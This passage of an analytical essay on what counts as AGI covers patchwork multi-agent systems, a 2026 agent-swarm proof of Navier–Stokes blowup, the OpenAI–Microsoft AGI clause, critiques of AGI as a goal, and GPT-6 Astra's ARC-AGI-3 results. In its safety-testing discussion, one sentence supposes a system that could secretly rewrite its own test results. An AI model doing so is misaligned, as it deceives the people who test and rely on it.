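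Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, think *g* gives this hope very little support, because the term has two meanings. The statistical *g*, which few researchers dispute, summarises test scores and accounts for about 40 per cent of their variation. The other *g* is a brain mechanism that is supposed to produce the pattern in the scores. Researchers have tried to identify this mechanism with working memory, processing speed, brain size and brain glucose use, among other things, but the links have often been weak or have failed to replicate.

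The pattern can also arise without any such mechanism. In the mutualist model of van der Maas and colleagues, separate mental processes help one another develop. A child with a good memory picks up words quickly, a large vocabulary makes arithmetic lessons easier to follow, and practice at arithmetic improves reasoning. By adulthood the child's scores on all four would tend to go together, although no single general ability produced them.

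Serpico and Frixione conclude that a single general-purpose mechanism, such as the one Wang proposes in NARS, may be the wrong way to imitate human intelligence. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants to copy the brain, but a weaker objection to NARS, which Wang derived from a principle about limited knowledge and resources. Serpico and Frixione themselves report that Wang and Goertzel had dismissed any strong connection between AGI and psychologists' concept of general intelligence.

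A simpler reason to keep *g* out of the argument on either side is that it measures differences between people. If everyone in a town had identical scores, there would be no variation for *g* to explain, yet each of them could still learn carpentry, Portuguese or chess. If anything, the mutualist model supports the AGI founders on a different point, because in that model human ability depends on how the parts of a mind affect one another as they grow.

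### What the 2007 reply achieves

Wang and Goertzel answered the doubt about generality by defining AGI as the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience".

This answers the Carlsen objection, because a person who loses to a chess program has still learned chess, and might go on to learn programming and write a better chess program. It only partly answers the no-free-lunch theorem. Experience gives a learner data about a new domain, but the theorem is about what to conclude from data, and more data won't help if the domain has no pattern or the learner's bias doesn't suit it. So "any domain" has to mean any domain with regularities the system can find.

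The definition also depends heavily on what counts as "proper." A system that needed ten million games to learn what a child learns in twenty would still have the potential to learn it, given enough games. It would be hard to show that any learner lacks potential in this sense, so the definition needs some limit on time and experience to distinguish a general system from one that is merely able to learn eventually. Wang's later proposal to measure how widely and how quickly a system's abilities grow provides something like this limit.

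### Services and patchworks

Goldfeder and colleagues want to build the best available specialists and, where necessary, join them into larger systems. Eric Drexler made a related argument in 2019 with his Comprehensive AI Services model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many modular services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. In the household, one service would load the laundry and another would keep track of the cat. Neither would need any aim beyond its own job, and together the services could handle a very wide range of tasks without any of them being general.

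Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version "patchwork AGI". They describe a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent takes the request and divides the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes the summary. They think general intelligence might first appear in a large network of such agents, perhaps without anyone noticing. It could develop slowly as agents acquire new skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better way of assigning the work.

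Their main reason is economic. Suppose a business has 1,000 tasks, and the best general model costs $1 per task. Specialist models could do 950 of the tasks for 5 cents each. Using the general model for everything would cost $1,000, while using it only for the 50 hard tasks would bring the total to $97.50. The saving depends heavily on the general model's price, though. At 10 cents per task, the totals would be $100 and $52.50, and the $47.50 saved might not cover the cost of sorting the tasks and checking that each went to the right model.

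The founders' complaint about mismatched components also applies here, but less strongly than it did in 2006. Agents built on language models can at least read each other's sentences, though they may still misunderstand them, and companies have introduced standard protocols that let agents find and use one another's skills.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork AGI could be recognised as a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of domains. This tests only ability. They compare such networks to both corporations and financial markets, but the two are very different when it comes to control. A corporation can have a plan, detect that it is failing, and change it. A market combines the decisions of traders who want different things, and it may produce a useful price without steering towards any goal of its own. A patchwork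 organised like a market could therefore be general without being a control system.

### Handovers on long tasks

Defenders of the single agent can reply that the financial report is a convenient example because it divides easily into short jobs. On a long task, a late decision often depends on some detail from the beginning that nobody thought worth passing on. If a task requires 50 handovers, and each has a 98 per cent chance of conveying everything the next agent will need, the chance that nothing important gets lost is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. A single agent would have no handovers. It would also know why it made the early decisions, so it could tell which to revisit when the plan ran into problems.

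Learning is another reason to prefer a single system. Services from different suppliers may never learn a lesson that spans their separate skills, such as checking the washing machine drum for cats.

These are good arguments, but they favour an idealised agent with a perfect memory. A language-model agent working from a summary of its earlier steps is much like a colleague who has just taken over the job. Tomašev and colleagues count limited context among the bottlenecks that a group can overcome, since each member can hold a different part of the problem in context. An agent that receives an unclear handover can also ask about it, which the calculation above leaves out. A single agent's advantage is probably largest when the parts of a task depend closely on one another and somebody has to act before there is time to ask.

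### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 a team of agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. They also produced a computer-checkable version of the proof.

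OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that all the agents working on the problem ran on one internal model, which was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff divided them into groups, and agents could send messages only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down.

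The staff also set the agents several easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the others, gave them the Euler solution, and switched to a better-trained version of the model when it became available. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the rest. The group that found the proof had received this help. It had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

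OpenAI describes no lead agent and does not explain how the agents within a group divided the work, but its figures give some idea of how closely they collaborated. On Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs, so if every message went to one recipient, at least 94 per cent of the pairs never exchanged any. The agents evidently worked alone for long stretches between messages, so this was a loosely coupled system in Thórisson's sense.

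The agents' work was also expensive. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens they wrote on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million.

### Were the agents one control system?

A control loop can span several programs or trains of thought. A team should count as a single control system if its members work towards a common goal and the results one member gets change what the others do.

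By this test, the winning group was probably one control system for as long as it ran. Its members worked on the same problem, could test ideas by running code, and shared their findings with each other. Without the human staff, the groups together did not form a single control system. The staff saw the Euler result, judged what it meant for Navier–Stokes, moved the agents and carried ideas from group to group. In Albus's terms, the staff were the top level of the hierarchy, with the slowest control loop and the longest planning horizon.

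This may be why press accounts describe the run differently. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes autonomous agents under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, while Smithsonian magazine reports that the agents worked "largely autonomously". Both accounts can be right, because the agents found the proof and the staff chose where to direct them.

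It is unclear how much the staff's decisions mattered, because OpenAI reports no run without them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that, in an earlier project, a swarm of agents from the coding startup Cursor spent a week building a web browser without human intervention. Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works". So a group of agents can keep going for days with no person in the top loop, although the result was much less impressive than OpenAI's and the agents ran on older models.

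The Navier–Stokes run is weaker evidence for patchwork AGI than one might expect from the number of agents. Tomašev and colleagues envisage agents with complementary skills, many of them cheap and narrow. The run instead used thousands of copies of one very capable model, which its developers had tested on more than mathematics. It is also unclear whether the group could do anything its members could not. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about a century's work for one agent. The group certainly saved time, but a single agent with a good enough memory might eventually have reached the same result.

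The run counts against the view that a long and difficult project needs a single agent, but mathematics suits a team unusually well. Agents can write an idea down in full, hand it to another agent and check it later, and the problem stays the same while they think. A robot that has to deal with a cat in the washing machine has none of these advantages.

Using one model for every agent also made it easier to keep the meaning of messages consistent, because the agents writing and reading them had the same training and interpreted them in much the same way. Agents from a dozen companies, trained differently and serving different customers, would need another way to establish shared meanings.

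## How the goal moved from a small community to large companies

In the 1990s, a researcher who talked about building a real thinking machine risked ridicule. "People thought you were a nutcase," Goertzel told Musser. According to Wang, general-purpose AI was less taboo by about 2007 but still far from popular. Today some of the world's richest companies are trying to build AGI, and Musser writes that the term has influenced where trillions of dollars were invested.

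The early AGI researchers could be dismissive too. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who worked in AI at the time, called the term AGI "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Bryson thought it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on limited aims. Work on many of those aims, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

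### From the mailing list to DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of the AGI pioneers, also used games to bring the goal into industry. He had just finished a master's degree when the founding book's title was discussed by email, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Legg later devised the universal intelligence score with Hutter, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014.

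In 2023, DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed a scale that, like the universal intelligence score, ignores how a system works inside. Its six levels are "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". The researchers rated ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as "emerging AGI" because these models equalled or slightly beat an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, told Scientific American that the group had deliberately focused on what a system can do. But they did not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must master to count as general.

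Two surveys counted AGI projects while the goal was moving into industry. In one, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum searched published papers, websites and other public information and found 45 active projects in 30 countries. Baum recorded each project's institution, size, nationality, goals, work on safety, military connections and whether it published its code. Most projects were academic or corporate. The stated goal was mostly to advance knowledge in academic projects and to benefit humanity in corporate ones. The three largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain.

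Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum updated the survey in 2020 and counted 72 projects in 37 countries. The increase may overstate the field's growth, because a second search can also find projects that the first one missed. A count of projects gives a few academics the same weight as DeepMind, so it is a poor measure of where most of the work was happening.

### AGI as economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is closer to Gubrud's from 1997, which was about replacing people in industry and war, than to anything in the founding book.

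Suppose a company sells a hundred separate programs that together cover most paid work. Each does one occupation better than people do, without supervision, and learns only when the company's engineers retrain it every month. This collection would arguably meet the charter's definition, which refers to "systems" in the plural. It would not be AGI in the founders' sense, because it has no shared architecture, does not learn during use and cannot take on a new kind of work until engineers build another program.

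Suppose another company builds a single agent that can learn any of the hundred occupations in a week, but always ends up slightly worse than an experienced worker. The field's founders would probably have been delighted with it, but it would fail OpenAI's test because it doesn't outperform people at any of these jobs.

The charter does keep one part of the original idea, since "highly autonomous" restores the self-control that Goertzel's 2014 definition had left out.

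"Most" is also ambiguous. In a town with 40 office workers who each earn $100,000 a year and 60 manual workers who each earn $50,000, the office workers earn $4 million of the total $7 million, or 57 per cent. A system that outperformed the office workers but could do no manual work would outperform people at most of the work by value, but at only 40 per cent of the jobs. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that a system's economic performance may also be impossible to measure until companies put it to work, and they may hold back for legal or ethical reasons.

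Many people now define AGI as the ability to do an office worker's job. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. An older test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

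OpenAI has not kept to one definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. Altman (2026) uses the term twice in *Our principles* without defining it. Huxiu reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term because it sounds too much like science fiction. Amodei instead writes of "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre, again a population rather than a single mind. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas finds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or consciousness.

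Subasioglu and Subasioglu (*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, 2025) argue that definitions based on performance give researchers no guidance about what to build. They propose grading a system from one to five by how many of five components it has, including built-in drives, knowledge structures that reorganise themselves, and a layer that coordinates the rest. This makes architecture part of the definition again, but a system could have all five components and still be incompetent. Graders would also have to agree on what counts as each component.

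An advantage of defining AGI by performance is that the definition doesn't assume anyone knows how intelligence works. Soar's designers and LeCun can agree on whether a system did a job well even if they disagree about the right set of modules. It also hardly matters to someone who may lose that job whether one system or a hundred replaces them.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft deal

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the charter's definition of AGI. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power. In return, OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no right to the new technology. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and the clause excluding AGI was meant to prevent one investor from owning something that was supposed to benefit everyone.

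VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that the nonprofit's directors would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI. Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited by Futurism, but the company accepted it because it was so far behind in AI. The same sources said OpenAI's executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent might be very valuable, but it would demonstrate ability in only one kind of work.

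Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the successive versions:

| Date | How the companies would establish AGI | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft's licence does not cover AGI |
| 2023, as later reported | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Microsoft loses access to new technology |
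| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue end |
| April 2026 | No test | Nothing, because fixed dates replace AGI |

The profit test came from documents that The Information obtained in 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents it as an addition to the requirement about valuable work. On its own, the test would have little to do with intelligence, since a narrow product such as a search engine can earn $100 billion, while a general system given away for free would earn nothing. The test set a specific figure, but it depended on whether the systems *could* earn that much, so people could still dispute the forecasts.

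The October 2025 agreement, which OpenAI (2025) summarised, made fewer terms depend on AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. It would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

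Reuters put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20 per cent, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from disputing it. The expert panel addressed this conflict of interest, but it would still have had to apply a definition that neither company had published. Reuters compared the clause to early catastrophe bonds, in which investors cover an insurer's losses from a disaster. Vague terms in those bonds led to years of litigation, and the bonds then moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

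On 27 April 2026 the companies switched to calendar dates, which are easier to observe than the earlier triggers. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI would keep paying a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. The change also let OpenAI sell all its products through other cloud companies, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google.

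Other contracts may still refer to AGI. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether the company goes public or achieves AGI. In its public statements, however, OpenAI now treats AGI mostly as a mission. Its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) still opens with the aim of making AGI benefit everyone. In September, reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was officially declaring AGI. According to Huxiu, he replied that the word was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

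In its charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Whether a rival has reached that point depends on whether AGI means outperforming people at most paid work or being generally smarter than they are. Altman doesn't repeat the pledge in his 2026 principles. He says only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

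### What AI researchers thought in 2025

While companies were building their plans around AGI, many researchers doubted both the method and the goal. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which Brachman had addressed twenty years earlier under its older name, published a study of the future of AI research. A panel of 24 researchers wrote it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and also surveyed the wider community, receiving 475 responses. AAAI (2025) reports that about 20 per cent of respondents were students, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 53 per cent were from North America.

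*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's headline narrowed this to language models, but the question covered current approaches in general. Because the question was only about scaling, someone who expected AGI soon from a new idea could have given the same answer as someone who thought AGI was impossible.

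Stuart Russell, a textbook author who contributed to the study, criticised the vast investments in scaling. He told *New Scientist*, in remarks quoted by TechSpot, that they had not come with a comparable effort to understand the systems.

On another question, about the goal itself, 77 per cent of respondents gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly. These figures add up to 100, so respondents apparently had to choose one. But the two aims are compatible, and a researcher who cared about both would probably choose the first. The result therefore shows that few respondents would put AGI ahead of safety, but it does not show that 77 per cent reject AGI as a goal.

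The survey is now a poor guide to what scaling can do. The respondents, mostly academics who chose to take part, answered before agents could work for days on a task or prove major mathematical theorems. "Current approaches" also means something different now, because developers have added much more reinforcement learning and better harnesses. Members of the panel discussed the subject again on film in December 2025, in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

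### The original community in 2026

The AGI conference met at San Francisco State University in 2026. Goertzel chairs the AGI Society, Wang is vice chair and edits its journal, and Joscha Bach is secretary. Hutter and Thórisson are on the board. The society relies partly on donations of digital assets from independent developers. By comparison, Reuters reported that Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle planned to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

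The small community and the large companies share people. Google hosted the 2011 conference at its headquarters, and Sutton, Norvig and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio have all spoken at the conference. Hutter co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2026 report on the path from AGI to superintelligence.

The small AGI community's research overlaps only partly with that of the large companies. Wang's introduction to the field, updated in February 2026, lists active AGI projects and puts all language models under a single entry, ChatGPT, because they are so similar at that level of description. The other entries include ACT-R, AERA and AIXI, as well as Cyc, whose team expected to write down at least a million common-sense facts, and Hierarchical Temporal Memory, which models a layer of the brain's neocortex. Wang complains that the media and large companies have led people to treat AGI and language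 models as the same thing.

Wang sorts AGI projects by what they try to reproduce: the brain's structure, human behaviour, the ability to solve hard practical problems, a set of mental functions, or a general principle of rationality. The best method for one of these aims is usually a poor method for the others. OpenAI's definition of AGI fits the practical problem-solving category, while Soar aims to reproduce mental functions and NARS a principle of rationality. If Wang is right, the companies' progress does not count for or against NARS, because the companies have a different aim.

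The AGI community has produced far fewer results than the large companies, and large language models have come closer to the breadth its founders wanted than any system from the founders' own conference. The companies have also adopted some of the community's older goals under new names. For example, Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning from one long stream of experience. Within the AGI community, OpenCog Hyperon's designers want to include language models. The overlap between the two groups may be growing, mostly because the companies' systems need memory and continual learning, which the AGI community worked on for decades.

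### Should AGI be the goal at all?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors think the whole field should give up the aim. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, which the authors say talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of Consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal.
- Supercharging Bad Science: vague concepts lead to experiments that cannot refute anything.
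- Presuming Value-Neutrality: researchers present political or ethical choices as technical ones.
- Goal Lottery: luck and incentives, such as money, decide which goals the field adopts.
- Generality Debt: researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized Exclusion: whole communities and disciplines have no part in setting the goals.

The Microsoft clause is an example of the first trap. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract that depended on the term "AGI", then spent years revising how they would decide when it applied. Laws could have the same problem. Wang told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit every definition of AGI.

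Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe several kinds of bad science. Some researchers say a model has "imagination" because it can link an object to its surroundings, without checking that the human ability is the same. Many papers report that a new method beat a benchmark but state no hypothesis that the result could have refuted, which blurs engineering with science. Others present open-ended exploration as if it had tested a prediction made in advance. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that these problems exist throughout machine learning. They argue only that a goal as vague as AGI gives researchers more freedom to decide afterwards what an experiment has shown.

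Their example of presumed neutrality is the universal intelligence score. The score depends only on the agent's rewards and the length of the program that describes its world, whether the agent is nursing a patient or counting pebbles. Deciding that only simplicity matters is a judgement about which abilities are worth having, even though it looks objective. OpenAI's definition reflects a different judgement, because it leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a relative.

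The fourth trap can also be used against the critics' conclusion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the decades in which researchers neglected neural networks, partly because gatekeepers favoured other approaches. The AGI community was in much the same position in 2006, when mainstream AI researchers regarded its goal as disreputable. A field that took pluralism seriously would have been more open to AGI projects then, and should presumably stay open to some now. The critics could accept this, because they object to a single goal for everyone. They recommend setting specific goals, pursuing several of them by several methods, and including more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is admirable but at least as vague as AGI.

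Defenders of the aim answer some of these points. Morris presents DeepMind's levels as a practical, empirical response to the controversy over definitions, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves credit Morris's group with openly examining the disagreements. Mitchell, who is critical of many AGI claims, describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Newell's complaint lends some support to that attempt, because researchers could pursue a hundred sensible, specific goals and never come to understand how a mind works. This is a reason for some researchers to work on the whole problem, but it does not require every laboratory to do so or governments to plan around it.

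The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, known for research on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the pursuit of AGI more harshly in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population through selective breeding, by way of transhumanism, which seeks to improve people through technology. They argue that the race to build AGI inherits the same ideal of a superior being, and that it harms marginalised people while its leaders promise a utopia.

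AGI does have links to several of these movements. Goertzel wrote a book called *A Cosmist Manifesto*, and Kurzweil and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist thought, sponsored the 2012 AGI conference. But the aim also has other roots. Newell and Laird came to it through psychology and computer science, and the Dartmouth proposal predates most of the seven movements. An idea's origins can't settle whether it is a good one, so this history is more useful for explaining why some wealthy people funded AGI than for deciding whether anybody should build it.

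Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of the history, that the makers of a system that is supposed to do anything anywhere cannot show that it is safe. Engineers normally specify what a product is for and the conditions it must withstand, such as a bridge's maximum load, then test it under those conditions. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do this for such a system, and they recommend building systems with a well-defined purpose instead.

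Bieger and Thórisson's air traffic controller suggests a partial answer. The airport could test the system on each task before relying on it for that task, and the job would have a definite scope even if the system's abilities did not. This works only if the system's other abilities don't interfere with the job, and a test of how well it spaces aircraft would not reveal, for example, that it could also rewrite its own test results.

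Wang accepts that crucial safety problems remain open but thinks speeding up AGI research is the way to solve them. Wang adds that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity. Some safety problems become clearer only when there is a system to study. But faster research also gives testers less time with each system, and Gebru and Torres objected that testers don't yet know what to test.

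## Whether today's systems act as coherent general controllers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was not unreasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports both remarks.

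Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Nvidia supplied the computing systems that trained Astra. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) notes that Huang had already said in March that he thought AGI had been achieved. OpenAI's leaders gave different answers. According to Huxiu, Sam Altman had said about a week before the launch that the company had not quite reached AGI, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80 per cent of the way to AGI.

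### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society replied within a week with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or standard of evidence. The paper therefore compares Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed, and concludes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

The proposed tests of general intelligence have little in common. Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can converse like a person. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something its designers cannot explain from its design. Other tests involve making coffee or holding down a job. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

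The society's table lists what each test evaluates and what Astra has achieved on it. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the table cites "prior GPT evidence", which comes from earlier models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. The society does not credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a more capable internal model found it and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

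That last decision matters because if a company could add up the abilities of all its models, a bundle of specialists would pass as AGI, which the founders wanted to rule out. Several of the society's officers build rival systems, so it is not a neutral judge, but outsiders made similar complaints. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition was stable enough to judge the claim against. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted there would ever be a single test, and expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't.

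Even without an agreed test, we can look at the evidence for each property the founders asked for. Brockman had relied heavily on one result from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no rules or stated goal and has to find out by acting what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes four abilities the games test: exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning while correcting course. These abilities make up most of a control loop, and the games test them in a setting the agent has not seen before.

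The organisers tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with that baseline, so an agent that tries everything until something works does badly.

Earlier in 2026 the best models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Astra's score depended on its harness, the software around the model:

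| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had found the reason for the gap in July, when it investigated an earlier model's poor results. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans behind those moves. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

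Suppose a player takes ten moves to work out that a switch opens a door only if a block is on a plate. If the note contains only "switch opens door", the player will later press the switch, see nothing happen, and have to solve the same problem again.

Lost reasoning probably doesn't fully explain Astra's gap. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to lose, yet the second harness still raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. How the harnesses handle long histories must account for much of that increase. Oddly, low effort scored worse than none under the standard harness, perhaps because a model that reasons a little in private writes less in the notes that are kept.

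### The model or the whole loop

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9 per cent score to the software surrounding the model. 吴 makes the milder claim that 62.7 per cent is closer to what the model can do by itself, while 99.9 per cent measures a complete, specially optimised system.

For the question of control, I think the complete system is the right thing to measure.

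Deleting a model's reasoning after each action puts it at a disadvantage because the people who set the human baseline kept their reasoning from one move to the next. A control system needs information to act on, just as a heater's rule can't control the temperature without readings from a thermometer.

ARC Prize has a reasonable case for reporting the lower score too. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. A general controller has to manage its own limited memory, and by this measure Astra does so only moderately well.

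A harness can also help in a way that should not count, when engineers build knowledge of the games into it. The ingenuity is then theirs, which was Voss and Jovanović's objection to narrow AI. The harness behind the 99.9 per cent only preserves reasoning and summarises long histories, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games with similar settings, so Astra itself seems to account for most of the score. A result from Strands Agents, which makes agent software, suggests the opposite. The company reports that its harness raised the score of a weaker model, Anthropic's Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. It was promoting its own product, and a useful check would be to run the same harness, unchanged, on a different kind of task.

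Astra's play was impressive, however the credit should be divided. With its reasoning kept, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. Astra also invented a compact, algebra-like notation for each game to record objects, rules and planned moves. In another trial, where it could run code, it faced a maze with guards. It wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened.

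Astra's lower score, 62.7 per cent, may still be higher than an ordinary person's. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, although Astra's score comes from a different set.

But the games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and pause while the player thinks. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

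### Breadth

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The AGI Society collected the scores:

| Test | Kind of work | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
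| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a command-line terminal | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

These percentages are not on a common scale, so 41.4 per cent on office workflows does not mean that Astra is worse at office work than an office worker. Test designers also look for tasks that current models fail, which keeps scores on new tests low. The table does show that one model can do useful work in all these areas without a separate program for each, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. This breadth supports Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already general.

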